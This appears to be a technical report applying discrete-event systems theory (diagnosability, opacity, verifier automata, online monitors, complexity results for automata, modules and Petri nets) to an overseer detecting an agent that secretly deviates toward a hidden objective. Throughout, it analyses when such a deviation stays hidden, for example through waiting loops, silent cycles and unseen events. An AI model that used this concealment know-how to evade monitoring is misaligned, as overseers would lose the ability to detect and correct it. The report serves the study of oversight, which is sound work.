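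The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NL, because it can encode the standard NL-complete problem of whether one node of a graph can reach another. Suppose an agent moves through the graph, producing the same visible tick whether it follows an edge or stays put. At the target node it may take the deviation h, after which it ticks forever. No overseer can distinguish the deviation from normal movement, so the agent is diagnosable exactly when it can never reach the target. Every problem in NL has a polynomial-time algorithm, whereas opacity is PSPACE-complete.

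A weaker requirement can take much more computation to test. A system is *weakly diagnosable* if every deviation has at least one continuation that would reveal it. The waiting variant is weakly diagnosable, since the deviating agent could always go on to copy a file. Comparing two twins is no longer enough, because the revealing continuation has to rule out every clean run at once, so the test must keep track of whole sets of states. The algorithm that Miao and colleagues propose takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps for n states, compared with 2⁴ⁿ for the previous one. For six states, that is 64 compared with 16,777,216. Weak diagnosability offers little protection against an agent that conceals its objective, because the agent chooses the continuation.

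### The diagnoser and the online monitor

Before the verifier, the test used a much larger automaton called a *diagnoser*, which Sampath and co-authors built in 1995. It is deterministic and takes the overseer's observations as input. Each of its states is an estimate that lists the states the system could be in and marks, for each one, whether the fault has occurred. They then looked for cycles of ambiguous estimates.

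Some of these cycles are harmless. In the fully observed running example, a loyal agent takes the overseer's estimate through {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2} and back to {0, 3}, so the overseer keeps becoming unsure, however long it watches. The system is still diagnosable because no deviating agent can complete that cycle. Yin separates the harmless cycles from the harmful ones by running the automaton of estimates alongside the agent's model. Diagnosability fails only if, in some cycle, the agent is in a deviating state while the estimate still contains a normal one.

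The number of estimates can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, suppose an agent with states 0 to 20 produces the events a and b in any order. In state 0, it can stay there on either event, or move to state 1 on an a. Each further event moves it to the next state, until it returns from state 20 to state 0. After any record, state i is in the estimate exactly when the ith most recent event was an a. The estimate therefore shows which of the last 20 events were a's, so the 21 states produce 2²⁰ estimates, or just over a million. The verifier for the same agent has at most 441 pairs. Jiang and colleagues point out that, in general, the complexity of the diagnoser method is exponential in the number of states and doubly exponential in the number of fault types.

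A diagnoser can be used both to check in advance whether detection is guaranteed and to detect deviations while the agent runs. The verifier does the advance check with less computation. To detect deviations during a run, an online monitor can store just the current estimate, update it with the rule from the first section whenever an observation arrives, and raise the alarm when every state in the estimate is a deviating one. It computes only the estimates that come up. The estimate takes one bit per state, so the 21-state agent needs 21 bits of memory instead of a table with a million entries.

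*Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) requires a correct monitor with delay k to output 0 on every fault-free run and 1 on every run that has gone more than k steps past the fault. When read, write and log are visible, the monitor for the running example meets both conditions with k = 2.

A loyal agent cannot set off the alarm, even if the system is not diagnosable, because the estimate always contains the agent's true state. This requires only that the model include everything the agent can do. Detection within k steps does depend on diagnosability, and the verifier supplies the value of k. The monitor is still worth running on the waiting variant because an alarm would prove deviation, though the absence of an alarm would not prove that the agent is loyal.

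No rule can detect deviations sooner than this monitor without risking false alarms, because the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the observations so far are inconsistent with every deviation-free run.

### Where the verdict can mislead

The proof of the cycle test does not use the two standing assumptions, that the agent never stops and that it never runs forever unobserved. Many published versions of the test need these assumptions and give wrong answers without them.

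The version of the test by Jiang and colleagues first compresses the model so that each step is one visible event. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* applies this test to an automaton that produces no visible events. The compression leaves a single state and no cycle, so the automaton passes as diagnosable, although an overseer would have no observations from which to detect a deviation.

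Silent cycles can also make the delay before detection unbounded in events even when it is bounded in observations. Suppose the agent in the running example can copy any number of files while it stays in state 4, and the overseer sees only read, write and log. The deadline is still two observations, because the log that eventually follows reveals the deviation. But there is no limit on the number of events, since the agent can copy any number of files after a single innocent read. An overseer who cares about the number of copied files therefore has to count events. A clock would help, because a long pause after a read would then count as an observation.

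Deadlocks can also produce the opposite error, in which a test classes a diagnosable system as not diagnosable. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) examines a 2011 algorithm by Moreira, Jesus and Basilio, who claimed that it needed neither assumption. In Zhang's counterexample, the fault leads to a dead state, from which no event is possible, while a fault-free run can loop silently elsewhere. The paired automaton then has a cycle in which only the normal twin moves, so the algorithm classes the system as not diagnosable. The system does meet the definition of diagnosability, because no run continues long enough after the fault to miss the detection deadline.

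Step 3 above avoids this error by requiring the deviating twin to move. Yin adds the same condition for models with silent cycles. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) describes a variant of the paired construction that needs no assumptions and still takes polynomial time.

Moreira and co-authors had proposed repairing deadlocks differently, by giving every dead state a silent self-loop. Zhang shows that this can change the correct answer. The faulty system in the counterexample is diagnosable without the loop, but with it the system can run forever unseen and is no longer diagnosable. The changed answer is arguably better for an overseer. Without the loop, an agent that deviates, does its damage and halts without a trace counts as diagnosable only because the definition sets no requirement for runs that end. Qiu and Kumar's 2006 definition does cover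 such runs, and under it the added loops are harmless.

Suppose the modeller adds a fairness assumption that a deviating agent must leave the waiting loop at some point. A failed test still shows that detection within a bound is not guaranteed, but it no longer shows that eventual detection is not guaranteed. To test for eventual detection, the modeller should count only cycles that the assumption allows the deviating twin to repeat forever. This restriction does not apply to the normal twin, because a clean run has to match only the finite record seen so far.

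A system can also pass the test with a delay too long to be useful. For example, an agent's normal round might have 1,001 steps, each either a read or a write, except that the last is always a read. At the start of a round, the agent may switch unseen to repeating a hidden round of 1,000 steps, with 999 reads and then one write. The overseer sees every read and write, but a loyal agent could have produced the same sequence until a write falls on the last step of a normal round. This first happens when the two kinds of round end together, after 1,000 × 1,001 = 1,001,000 steps. At one step per second, the overseer waits more than eleven days for certainty. The delay equals the number of mixed pairs, so the general bound of N events cannot be lowered.

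An overseer who needs to detect a deviation within D steps should therefore test for that delay directly. Bollig reduces this test to a search for a deviating run and a clean run whose records still agree D steps after the deviation. The search takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the value of D.

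## Testing whether a deviation can stay hidden for good

An agent that fails the diagnosability test has at least one deviating run that can stay hidden forever, but other deviating runs may still expose it. To learn whether every deviating run can stay hidden, the overseer has to compute every state estimate that could arise and check whether any contains only deviating states. A record that leads to such an estimate exposes the agent, so the system is opaque exactly when no such record exists.

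If an agent can deviate and passes the diagnosability test, every deviation is eventually detected, so the system cannot be opaque. Since the verifier takes much less computation to build, it makes sense to run it first and search the estimates only if the agent fails.

### Building the observer automaton

The *observer automaton* has the overseer's possible estimates as its states, and its transitions show how each visible event changes the estimate. The usual way to build it is the *subset construction*, a standard method for turning a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one:

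1. Put the overseer's first estimate on a list.
2. Take an estimate off the list and apply the update rule from the first section to it, once for each visible event.
3. Add every non-empty result to the list, unless it has come up before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until an estimate lies wholly inside X_F, the set of deviating states, or until the list is empty. In the first case the system is not opaque. In the second it is.

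Suppose the overseer of the running example sees only read and write. The first estimate is {0, 3}, and the construction gives:

| Estimate | After read | After write |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 3} | {1, 4, 5, 6} | impossible |
| {1, 4, 5, 6} | impossible | {0, 2, 3} |
| {0, 2, 3} | {1, 4, 5, 6} | impossible |

After a read, a loyal agent is in state 1. A deviating agent may have copied and logged unseen, so it could be in state 4, 5 or 6. After the next write, a loyal agent is in state 2, back in state 0 after an unseen log, or in state 3 if it has just taken h. The list is then empty. All three estimates contain a normal state, so the deviation is opaque.

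If the overseer also sees log, the search reaches {6} after the record "read, log", as in the first section. State 6 is deviating, so the system is not opaque and the search can stop.

### How quickly the estimates multiply

A seven-state agent has at most 127 non-empty estimates. Each state is either in an estimate or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 sets, including the empty one. Each additional state doubles the number of sets, so the nine-state waiting variant has at most 511 non-empty estimates, and a 100-state agent has at most about 10³⁰.

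Many agents reach only a few of these estimates. The running example reaches three when the overseer sees read and write, six when it also sees log, and seven when it sees everything except h. Other agents reach exponentially many, and the search may have to check them all before finding the one that matters.

Balun, Masopust and Osička, in *K-Step Opacity Benchmarks for Discrete Event Systems*, construct an automaton whose estimates count down in binary. Each of n binary digits has a "1" state and a "0" state, and there is one extra state q, for 2n + 1 states in total. Each digit also has one visible event, from a₀ for the lowest digit to aₙ₋₁ for the highest. The initial estimate contains the "1" state of every digit. The event for the lowest digit that is still 1 subtracts one from the number. Any other event adds q to the estimate permanently. With three digits, the events a₀, a₁, a₀,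 a₂, a₀, a₁, a₀ take the estimate from 111 down to 000, and no other sequence does.

Now let the "0" states be the secret ones. The estimate contains only secret states when the count reaches 000, and at no other time, so exactly one record exposes the secret. With 20 digits, the automaton has 41 states and that record is 1,048,575 events long. Someone who examined every record of up to a million events would miss it and might wrongly conclude that the system is opaque.

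### Why the problem is PSPACE-complete

Storing the observer automaton can take exponential memory, but a search for a revealing estimate can check the estimates one at a time. Bollig uses this to prove that opacity is in PSPACE.

Suppose first that an algorithm may guess. It stores the current estimate, using one bit per state, guesses the next visible event, and overwrites the old estimate with the new one. If it reaches an estimate inside X_F, the system is not opaque. For n states, it can stop after 2ⁿ steps, because there are at most 2ⁿ estimates and the shortest path to any of them never repeats one. Counting to 2ⁿ takes about n bits, so the total memory is proportional to n.

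Savitch's theorem removes the guessing but squares the memory. To decide whether estimate B is reachable from estimate A in at most 2ᵏ events, the algorithm tries every possible midpoint M. For each M, it checks whether M is reachable from A, and then whether B is reachable from M, in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ events each, reusing the same memory for the second check. The checks nest about n levels deep and each level stores a few estimates of n bits, so the total memory is on the order of n² bits, or a few hundred kilobytes for a thousand states. The running time can be around 2^(n²), which makes the method impractical, but membership in PSPACE depends only on memory.

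For the other half of the proof, Bollig uses a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete, the *universality problem*: given a nondeterministic automaton N over an alphabet Γ, does N accept every finite string of letters from Γ? N accepts a string if at least one of its paths for that string ends in an accepting state. Adapted to an overseer who works from a projection, the reduction turns N into an agent as follows:

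1. At the start, the agent may take h unseen. It can then produce any string of letters from Γ, followed by an end marker # that repeats forever.
2. If it does not take h, the agent follows the transitions of N. It can produce # only from an accepting state of N, and then it repeats # forever.
3. The overseer sees every letter and every #, but not h.

A deviating agent can therefore produce the record w# for every string w, while a loyal agent can produce it only if N accepts w. If N accepts every string, a loyal agent can produce every record that a deviating agent can, including unfinished records with no # yet, so the agent is opaque. If N rejects some string w, the record w# reveals the deviation. The agent is thus opaque exactly when N is universal. Building the agent from N takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time test for opacity would give a polynomial-time test for universality,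 and therefore for every problem in PSPACE.

Universality is hard to test because a string can record a whole computation by a machine with limited memory, listing the memory's contents after each step. An automaton of modest size can guess where a string breaks the machine's rules and check only that place. It can therefore accept every string except the correct records of computations that end in "yes", so it is universal exactly when no computation of the machine ends in "yes".

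Simplifying the agent often does not make the test easier. Balun and Masopust (2019), in *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems*, prove that the problem is still PSPACE-complete for deterministic automata with two visible events and one unseen event, even if the only cycles are loops from a state to itself, so that the agent can never return to a state it has left. If the agent has no cycles at all, and so must eventually stop, the problem is coNP-complete. (A problem is in *coNP* if a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "no" answer.) Simplifying the secret does not remove the difficulty either, since *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* proves PSPACE-completeness for systems with a single secret state.

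### One match, or a match for every run

The verifier test for diagnosability takes polynomial time because it only searches for one matching pair of runs. Refuting opacity requires finding a deviating run and then showing that no clean run matches it.

Suppose a loyal agent silently decides before each read whether to write or log afterwards, while a deviating agent reads first and decides later. Both can produce "read, write" and "read, log", so the deviation is opaque. After the read, a loyal agent is in one of two states, one that permits only write and one that permits only log, but the deviating agent can still do either. A test that tracks only one loyal state alongside the deviating agent could follow the wrong one and falsely report that the deviation is exposed.

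A correct test has to track the deviating agent's state x together with the set Z of all normal states that fit the record. The agent is exposed when Z becomes empty. The verifier has at most n² pairs of states, but there can be up to n·2ⁿ combinations of x and Z. If the overseer's sensors are good enough that Z never contains more than one state, there are only about n² combinations, and the test takes polynomial time.

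Yin traces the hardness to the alternating quantifiers in "for every secret run, there exists a matching run". Zhao and colleagues write diagnosability and opacity in HyperLTL, a logic for statements about several runs at once. Each additional alternation in a HyperLTL formula raises the complexity of checking it by one exponential level. Opacity has one alternation, while diagnosability has none because it is a statement about all pairs of runs.

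Balun and Masopust's 2019 paper also considers *weak opacity*, which holds if at least one secret run looks the same as some non-secret run. Deciding whether such a pair exists is NL-complete, just like diagnosability, so secrecy itself is not what makes opacity hard to test. The hardness of opacity therefore does not protect the overseer from an agent that plans its own concealment, because the agent needs only one hidden run, and finding one is just as easy.

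### The cost of each notion of opacity

*Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* classifies six notions of opacity, four of which the report has already introduced. The other two are *language-based opacity*, where the secret is a set of runs instead of a set of states, and *initial-and-final-state opacity*, where it is a pair of states, such as "started in 0 and is now in 3". The table below gives the paper's results, with running times updated from later work. In the table, n is the number of states, ℓ is the number of kinds of visible event, and m is the number of transitions left after removing the unseen events from the model.

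| Notion | One kind of visible event | Two or more kinds | Running time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-state | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete | ℓ·2ⁿ |
| Initial-state | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete | ℓ·2ⁿ |
| Language-based | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete | (n + mℓ)·2ⁿ |
| K-step | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete | (n + m)·2ⁿ |
| Infinite-step | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete | (n + m)·2ⁿ |
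| Initial-and-final-state | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2^(n²), times a polynomial |

With only one kind of visible event, a record is just a number of ticks. Naming a number of ticks after which the estimate contains only secret states proves that a system is not current-state opaque. That number may be exponentially large, but it has at most about n binary digits, so repeated squaring of the transition matrix gives the estimate in polynomial time. Initial-state opacity is even easier to test, because an agent that can produce k ticks can also produce fewer. The test only has to compare the largest number of ticks possible from secret and from non-secret starting states.

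An overseer with so little information usually cannot detect a permanent deviation. If a loyal agent can keep ticking forever, it can produce every possible record, and the deviation is opaque. The exception is when the overseer sees an event that a loyal agent never produces. In the running example, an overseer who sees only copy events learns of the deviation at the first one.

The last row of the table corrects the original, which gave about 2²ⁿ for initial-and-final-state opacity. *Speed Me up if You Can* (Balun, Masopust and Osička, 2023) gives 2^(n²) for the general case. The overseer has to track which starting states could have led to which current states, which takes a table of n² yes-or-no entries instead of a list of n. With five states, the list has 2⁵ = 32 possible values and the table has 2²⁵ = 33,554,432. In *On Algorithms verifying Initial-and-Final-State Opacity*, Masopust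 and Osička (2024) found an automaton with five states and 13 events that the existing algorithms could not settle in 48 hours. Software designed to test whether one automaton's language contains another's took a few milliseconds. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists that always needs only about 2ⁿ steps.

### Secrets that come out later

A search through current estimates is not enough for a temporary secret, which later events can expose. Yin and Lafortune (2017), in *A new approach for the verification of infinite-step and K-step opacity*, introduced the *two-way observer* for this case. It combines two observer automata:

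- The forward observer starts from the agent's starting states and follows the record up to the moment in question. It gives the states the agent could have reached by then.
- The backward observer uses the agent's model with every transition reversed. It starts from the set of all states and reads the later part of the record from end to beginning. It gives the states from which the agent could have produced that part.

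The states that appear in both sets are the ones the agent could have been in at that moment. The system is infinite-step opaque if, for every pair of forward and backward sets, this overlap is empty or contains a non-secret state. For K-step opacity, the backward observer reads at most K events.

In the fully observed waiting variant with state 4 as the only secret state, the forward set after a read is {1, 4, 7}. If copy follows, the backward set and the overlap are both {4}, which exposes the secret. If write follows, the backward set is {1, 6, 7} and the overlap is {1, 7}, so the agent was not in state 4 after the read.

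Each observer can have up to 2ⁿ states, so the two combined can have up to 2²ⁿ, or 262,144 for the nine-state variant. *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* replaces the backward observer with the combinations of x and Z described above, where x is now a secret state and Z is the set of non-secret states in the same estimate. In the example, the algorithm starts from x = 4 and Z = {1, 7}. Copy takes x to 5 and leaves Z empty, which exposes the secret. There are at most n·2ⁿ combinations of x and Z, or 4,608 for nine states, and the running time does not depend on K. According to Balun and Masopust, in *Verifying Weak and Strong k-Step Opacity in Discrete-Event Systems*, older methods, including the two-way observer, have a better worst case only if K is below 2 log n / log ℓ, which is about 10 for a thousand states and four kinds of visible event.

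Another approach turns the question about the past into one about the present. *K-Step Opacity Benchmarks for Discrete Event Systems* adds two copies of the agent's model and a visible marker event, which can occur once, at any time. The marker moves an agent in a secret state to the first copy and an agent in a non-secret state to the second, and the agent then continues as before in either copy. An overseer who is certain that the agent is now in the first copy therefore knows that it was in a secret state when the marker occurred. A test for current-state opacity, applied to this larger model, thus also decides infinite-step opacity. For K-step opacity, the model also needs a counter that ends the search after K events, and the binary countdown described above can do this with few states (33 for K = 50,000).

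K-step opacity hides only *when* the agent was in a secret state. The overseer may still be certain that the agent visited one either just before or just after a particular event, without knowing which. *Strong* K-step opacity requires that the overseer never be certain that any such visit took place during the last K observations. Balun and Masopust translate the strong version into the ordinary one in polynomial time, so the same algorithms decide both. The difference between the two versions does not matter for a permanent deviation like h, but it does for an agent that takes up a hidden objective for a few steps and then drops it, because an overseer deciding whether to trust such an agent may need to know only that it did so.

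### What the hardness means for an overseer

The hardness limits what the overseer can certify in advance, and future algorithms are unlikely to help much with the worst instances. *Speed Me up if You Can* proves that, under the strong exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can decide opacity for an automaton with n states in 2^(n/c) steps for any c greater than 2, ignoring polynomial factors. The hypothesis is roughly that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes about as long as trying every assignment of its variables. The paper turns a formula with k variables into an automaton with 2k + 2 states, and one particular record takes the estimate through all 2ᵏ assignments. The record ends with only secret states in the estimate unless one of the assignments satisfies the formula, in which case a non-secret state enters. For an agent with 100 states, the result leaves room to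 reduce the worst case from about 10³⁰ steps to about 10¹⁵, but not much further.

Typical instances can be far easier. *K-Step Opacity Benchmarks for Discrete Event Systems* reports tests of current-state opacity on 11,710 automata with an average of 2,862 states. The plain observer construction settled 11,632 of them within five minutes each. A second program, based on the combinations of x and Z, kept only the smallest sets Z for each x, because any record that empties a set also empties its subsets. It settled slightly fewer automata, 11,604, but was faster on 8,391 of them. Most of the automata came from real verification problems, such as controlling an elevator or the patient table in an MRI scanner. None modeled an agent with a hidden objective, so the success rate may not carry over to such agents. Masopust and Osička also consider a few thousand states far too few for industrial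 models, and systems made of several interacting components are harder still to test.

The online monitor avoids the problem because it keeps only the current estimate and works even if no one has managed to test the system for opacity. Without that test, however, the overseer does not know whether the alarm can ever go off.

If an unfinished search finds a revealing record, that shows the system is not opaque, and anyone can confirm this by following the estimate along that record. Finding no such record before the search is complete does not settle whether the system is opaque.

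The overseer can sometimes prove opacity without listing any estimates, by pairing each deviating state with a single normal state that can match all its visible moves, so that each matched move leads to another such pair. When the overseer of the running example sees only read and write, state 3 pairs with state 0, and states 4, 5 and 6 pair with state 1. Each deviating run therefore has a loyal match, so the system is opaque. An algorithm can find such a pairing, or establish that there is none, in polynomial time. However, some opaque systems have no such pairing, including the one in which a loyal agent decides before each read and a deviating agent decides afterwards.

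## How the cost of these tests grows with larger models

The tests for diagnosability and opacity both start from a list of the agent's states, which nobody writes by hand for a large system. Lafortune and colleagues recount that the Michigan group modelled a heating system by describing components such as the valve, the pump and the controller separately, then merging the descriptions by *parallel composition*. An event shared by several components then occurs only when all of them can take it, while each component takes its private events alone. An agent with a planner, a memory and several tools would call for the same approach.

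Complexity theory measures the time or memory a test needs relative to the length of the model's description. A short description can represent a huge number of states, so the same question usually falls into a higher complexity class when the model is described more compactly.

### Ten modules of ten states

Suppose an agent has ten modules with ten states each. The description lists only 100 module states, but the agent can be in any of 10¹⁰ joint states.

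The test for diagnosability compares pairs of joint states. There are up to 10²⁰ pairs, too many to list, but the search needs to store only two of them at a time, as with a single automaton. Each pair takes 20 digits, one for each module in each twin, and an eleventh module would add two more. Memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of modules, which puts the problem in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, according to *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (Masopust and Yin, 2017).

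The test for opacity needs estimates, which are sets of joint states. Storing one estimate takes one bit per joint state, or 10¹⁰ bits (1.25 gigabytes) in total. An eleventh module raises this to 12.5 gigabytes. The number of possible estimates is 2 to the power 10¹⁰, which has about three billion digits. The online monitor is also affected, since it has to store one estimate.

Masopust and Yin prove that deciding opacity for modular systems is complete for *EXPSPACE*, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, the corresponding class for polynomial memory, so no algorithm can decide modular opacity in polynomial memory or polynomial time, even if P equals NP.

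Masopust and Yin's proof extends the universality argument from the previous section, in which an automaton guesses where a string breaks a machine's rules. To check its guess, the automaton has to compare a memory cell with the same cell one step later. These two entries are a whole memory's length apart in the string, and a single automaton needs a separate state for every position in between. Modules can measure this distance with far fewer states. They give each of n modules six states and one binary digit. Unseen shared events determine which digits to flip, and a visible letter follows each event, so the modules count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 while producing exactly 2ⁿ − 1 visible letters. Ten modules with 60 states in total can measure a distance of 1,023 letters. A small set of modules can therefore check computations that use exponential memory.

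The counter requires the modules to share events that the overseer cannot see. Masopust and Yin show that modular opacity is only PSPACE-complete if every shared event is visible. In that case, each unseen event involves only one module, so the overseer can keep a separate estimate for each module, and the joint estimate consists of all combinations of the states in those estimates. For the ten modules, the separate estimates take ten lists of ten bits, or 100 bits instead of ten billion.

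### The classes, model by model

The transitions of a Petri net remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. The net's state is its *marking*, the number of tokens in each place. In a *safe* net, no place ever holds more than one token, so a safe net with 20 places has at most 2²⁰ markings, or just over a million. In a general net, a place can hold any number of tokens, so the net can model an agent with a queue of unlimited length. A *timed automaton* is a finite automaton with clocks that measure real time. One of its transitions might require that at least two seconds have passed since the last read.

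| Model | Diagnosability | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Single finite automaton | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Interacting modules | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Safe Petri net | PSPACE-complete, if the net is convergent | ESPACE-complete |
| General Petri net | EXPSPACE-complete, without fairness | undecidable |
| Timed automaton | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

The complexity classes for Petri nets come from Bérard, Haar and colleagues (2018). A net is *convergent* if it cannot run forever without producing a visible event. *ESPACE* allows memory up to 2 raised to a fixed multiple of the input size, slightly less than EXPSPACE allows. This is enough for safe nets because an estimate for n places is a set of up to 2ⁿ markings.

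For timed automata, the twin construction gives another timed automaton, with one set of clocks for each twin. The clocks can take infinitely many values, but what can happen next depends only on their whole-number parts, up to the largest number in the model, and on the order of their fractional parts. There are therefore finitely many cases, and a search can store one of them in polynomial memory. Checking opacity again involves the universality problem, which is undecidable for timed automata if time is dense (there is always another instant between any two). Bollig and colleagues give this as their reason for using discrete time steps.

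### Counters without a limit

We can turn the running example into a Petri net by making each state a place and marking the current state with a single token. If we add another place, the store, which gains a token whenever the agent copies a file, the net has infinitely many markings.

If the overseer sees only read and write, each lap the twins make from (3, 0) back to (3, 0) now leaves one more token in the store. No pair of markings recurs, so a search for an exact cycle finds nothing. But extra tokens never prevent a transition, so whatever the twins could do before the lap they can do again after it. The test can therefore look for a stretch that ends with at least as many tokens in every place as it started with. Dickson's lemma guarantees that in any infinite sequence of lists of k natural numbers, some list is followed later by one that is at least as large in every entry, so every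 infinite run contains such a stretch.

*Deciding Detectability for Labeled Petri Nets* (Masopust and Yin, 2018) uses this argument for a related property, *strong detectability*, which requires that the overseer always know the exact marking after enough observations. The twin of a Petri net is also a Petri net, so the search for a suitable stretch can be written in an existing logic for paths through such nets and settled by that logic's algorithms. *A New Approach for Diagnosability Analysis of Petri Nets Using Verifier Nets* (Cabasino, Giua and colleagues) applies the twin construction to diagnosability itself, for nets with and without a limit on tokens.

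No such method can exist for opacity. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Decidability of Opacity Verification Problems in Labeled Petri Net Systems*, prove this with a construction that works as follows when applied to an agent:

1. Take any two Petri nets, N₁ and N₂.
2. At the start, the agent makes an unseen choice. If it deviates, it runs N₁, and if it stays loyal, it runs N₂.
3. At any later point, a visible event z may end the run. It leads to a secret marking if the agent was running N₁ and to a non-secret one if it was running N₂.

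The agent is opaque exactly when N₂ can produce every record that N₁ can. No algorithm can decide this for arbitrary Petri nets, so none can decide opacity. Comparing token counts does not help, because to show that a record exposes the agent, the overseer must establish that a loyal agent could not have produced it, and extra tokens might let a loyal agent do so.

Masopust and Yin's 2018 paper proves that opacity remains undecidable for Petri nets even when only one marking is secret. In their construction, the net removes its leftover tokens one visible event at a time, so that all the relevant runs end in the same marking. By contrast, *critical observability* requires the overseer always to know whether the current state is critical. *Critical Observability for Automata and Petri Nets* (2018) shows that this property becomes decidable for Petri nets if the set of critical markings or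 its complement is finite.

The EXPSPACE result for diagnosability assumes no fairness condition. *Diagnosability under Weak Fairness* defines *weak fairness* to mean that no transition from a chosen set can stay enabled forever without firing. Bérard and colleagues show that when weak fairness is assumed for some transitions but not for fault events, testing for a failure of diagnosability is equivalent to the *reachability problem*, which is whether a net can reach a given marking. That problem is decidable, but known algorithms can need memory that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

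Weak fairness would not help the overseer of the waiting variant. Each time the agent enters the waiting loop, the read that leads to copying is unavailable until the next round. Because that read is never continuously enabled, an agent that waits forever satisfies weak fairness. The overseer would need the stronger assumption that the agent eventually takes any option that keeps becoming available.

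### General requirements about knowledge and time

An overseer may need more than diagnosability and opacity. For example, it may need to know at every review whether the agent has logged each copy made since the previous review. A general checker takes a model and any formula built from knowledge and time operators, and decides whether every run of the model satisfies the formula.

This problem is PSPACE-complete for formulas about one observer's knowledge that refer only to the present and future. In 2026, Bollig and colleagues proved that adding past operators makes it EXPSPACE-complete. The checker needs more memory because two runs can end in the same state with different histories, so its estimate must contain pairs of a system state and the status of the formula's claims about the past. This automates the earlier splitting of the waiting variant's states into versions before and after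 the first copy. With m independent facts about the past, each state can have 2ᵐ versions, and an estimate needs a bit for each version. For a seven-state agent, one estimate can require nearly a megabyte with 20 such facts and nearly a terabyte with 40.

For the matching lower bound, Bollig and colleagues use an EXPSPACE-complete tiling puzzle, where the task is to fill a grid 2ᵐ cells wide and of any height with tiles whose colours match wherever they touch. The model outputs the grid row by row and numbers the columns, so a cell and the one above it lie 2ᵐ cells apart in the record. It may also tag any two cells, and the observer cannot see the tags. The formula requires the observer to know that if the tags mark a cell and the one above it, the colours match. The observer can know this only if it holds for every possible placement of the tags, so a short formula with a single knowledge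 operator checks the whole grid. The past operators compare the column numbers.

The result does not make diagnosability or opacity harder to test, because their formulas are fixed and refer to only one past fact. For other properties, the computation required grows with the length and complexity of the formula expressing what the overseer wants to know. It grows much more if formulas can freely nest one observer's knowledge inside another's ("A knows that B does not know"). In that case, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time, even without past operators.

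### Keeping the tests feasible

These complexity classes describe the hardest instances. Yin notes that much less is known about how much computation the tests need in practice, and calls for standardized benchmarks and broader numerical studies. The benchmark results in the previous section are encouraging, but those automata averaged fewer than 3,000 states, while the ten small modules above have ten billion joint states.

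Some methods need less computation because they avoid listing every state. If ten modules each take one independent step, a joint automaton has 1,024 states and 3,628,800 paths through them, one for each order of the steps, while a Petri net needs only ten transitions. *Distributed Diagnosability Analysis with Petri Nets* (2015) exploits this by testing the net directly. For nets with a limit on tokens, Tong, Lan and Seatzu (2022), in *Verification of K-step and infinite-step opacity of bounded labeled Petri nets*, use a *basis reachability graph*, which keeps only some of the markings. They report that it is more efficient than the standard methods that use the full graph.

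A modeller can also choose restrictions that lower the cost:

- Make every event that two modules share visible to the overseer. For an agent built from software components, this means recording all the messages between them.
- Keep the number of modules small. Three modules of ten states have only 1,000 joint states, which either test can usually handle.
- Put a limit on every queue and counter. The Petri net then has finitely many markings, and opacity becomes decidable.
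- Measure time in whole ticks, use fewer clocks, or consider only a limited period. Yin lists all three among the restrictions that can make timed opacity decidable. They do not always make it cheap: three clocks that count to 60 and then register only "more than 60" can multiply the number of states by 62³, or 238,328.

If the real agent does not obey a restriction in the model, the verdict may be wrong. Suppose the model limits a queue to 100 items, but the agent's queue can grow longer. If the diagnosability test finds a deviating run and a clean run that look alike forever, the agent is not diagnosable, because both are also runs of the real agent. If the agent passes, the guarantee covers only runs in which the queue stays within the limit. For opacity, either verdict can be wrong. The model may leave out a clean run that matches a deviating run that seemed to expose the agent, or a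 deviating run that would expose an agent that seemed opaque.

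## When detection is a matter of probability

The tests so far count every possible run, however unlikely. The waiting variant, for example, fails the diagnosability test even if a deviating agent would almost never stay in its waiting loop forever. If the modeller knows how likely each step is, the overseer can ask how probable detection is and can accept a small error rate to get an earlier answer.

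### Certainty without a deadline

The modeller gives each transition a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions leaving any state must add up to one. The automaton is then a *Markov chain* with labelled transitions, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state.

In the waiting variant with every event except h visible, suppose a deviating agent copies a file in each cycle with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits. The probability that it copies nothing in n cycles is 0.9ⁿ. For n = 44 this is 0.0097, so the overseer has a just over 99% chance of catching the agent within 44 cycles. But 0.9ⁿ never reaches zero, so no fixed number of cycles guarantees detection, and the agent is still not diagnosable.

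Thorsley and Teneketzis (2005), in *Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems*, defined a weaker property that covers this case. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, restate the definition, which in the notation used here is as follows. A system is *A-diagnosable* if

for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that, for every run s that ends with the first deviation and every n ≥ N, Pr( X̂(P(st)) ⊄ X_F ) < ε,

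where t is a random continuation of s with n events. In words, the probability that the overseer is still unsure n events after the deviation tends to zero. The overseer still never raises a false alarm, because it waits until the estimate contains only deviating states.

The waiting variant is A-diagnosable. The running example is not if the overseer sees only read and write, because the deviation is then opaque.

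The exact probabilities do not affect whether a model is A-diagnosable, as long as every transition has a fixed probability above zero. Masopust and Yin point out that the probabilities change only how quickly the chance of a miss shrinks. If the agent copies with probability 0.01 per cycle, the overseer needs 459 cycles instead of 44 to reach a 99% chance of detection. A-diagnosability is therefore equivalent to the weak diagnosability described earlier, which requires only that every deviating run have some continuation that would expose it.

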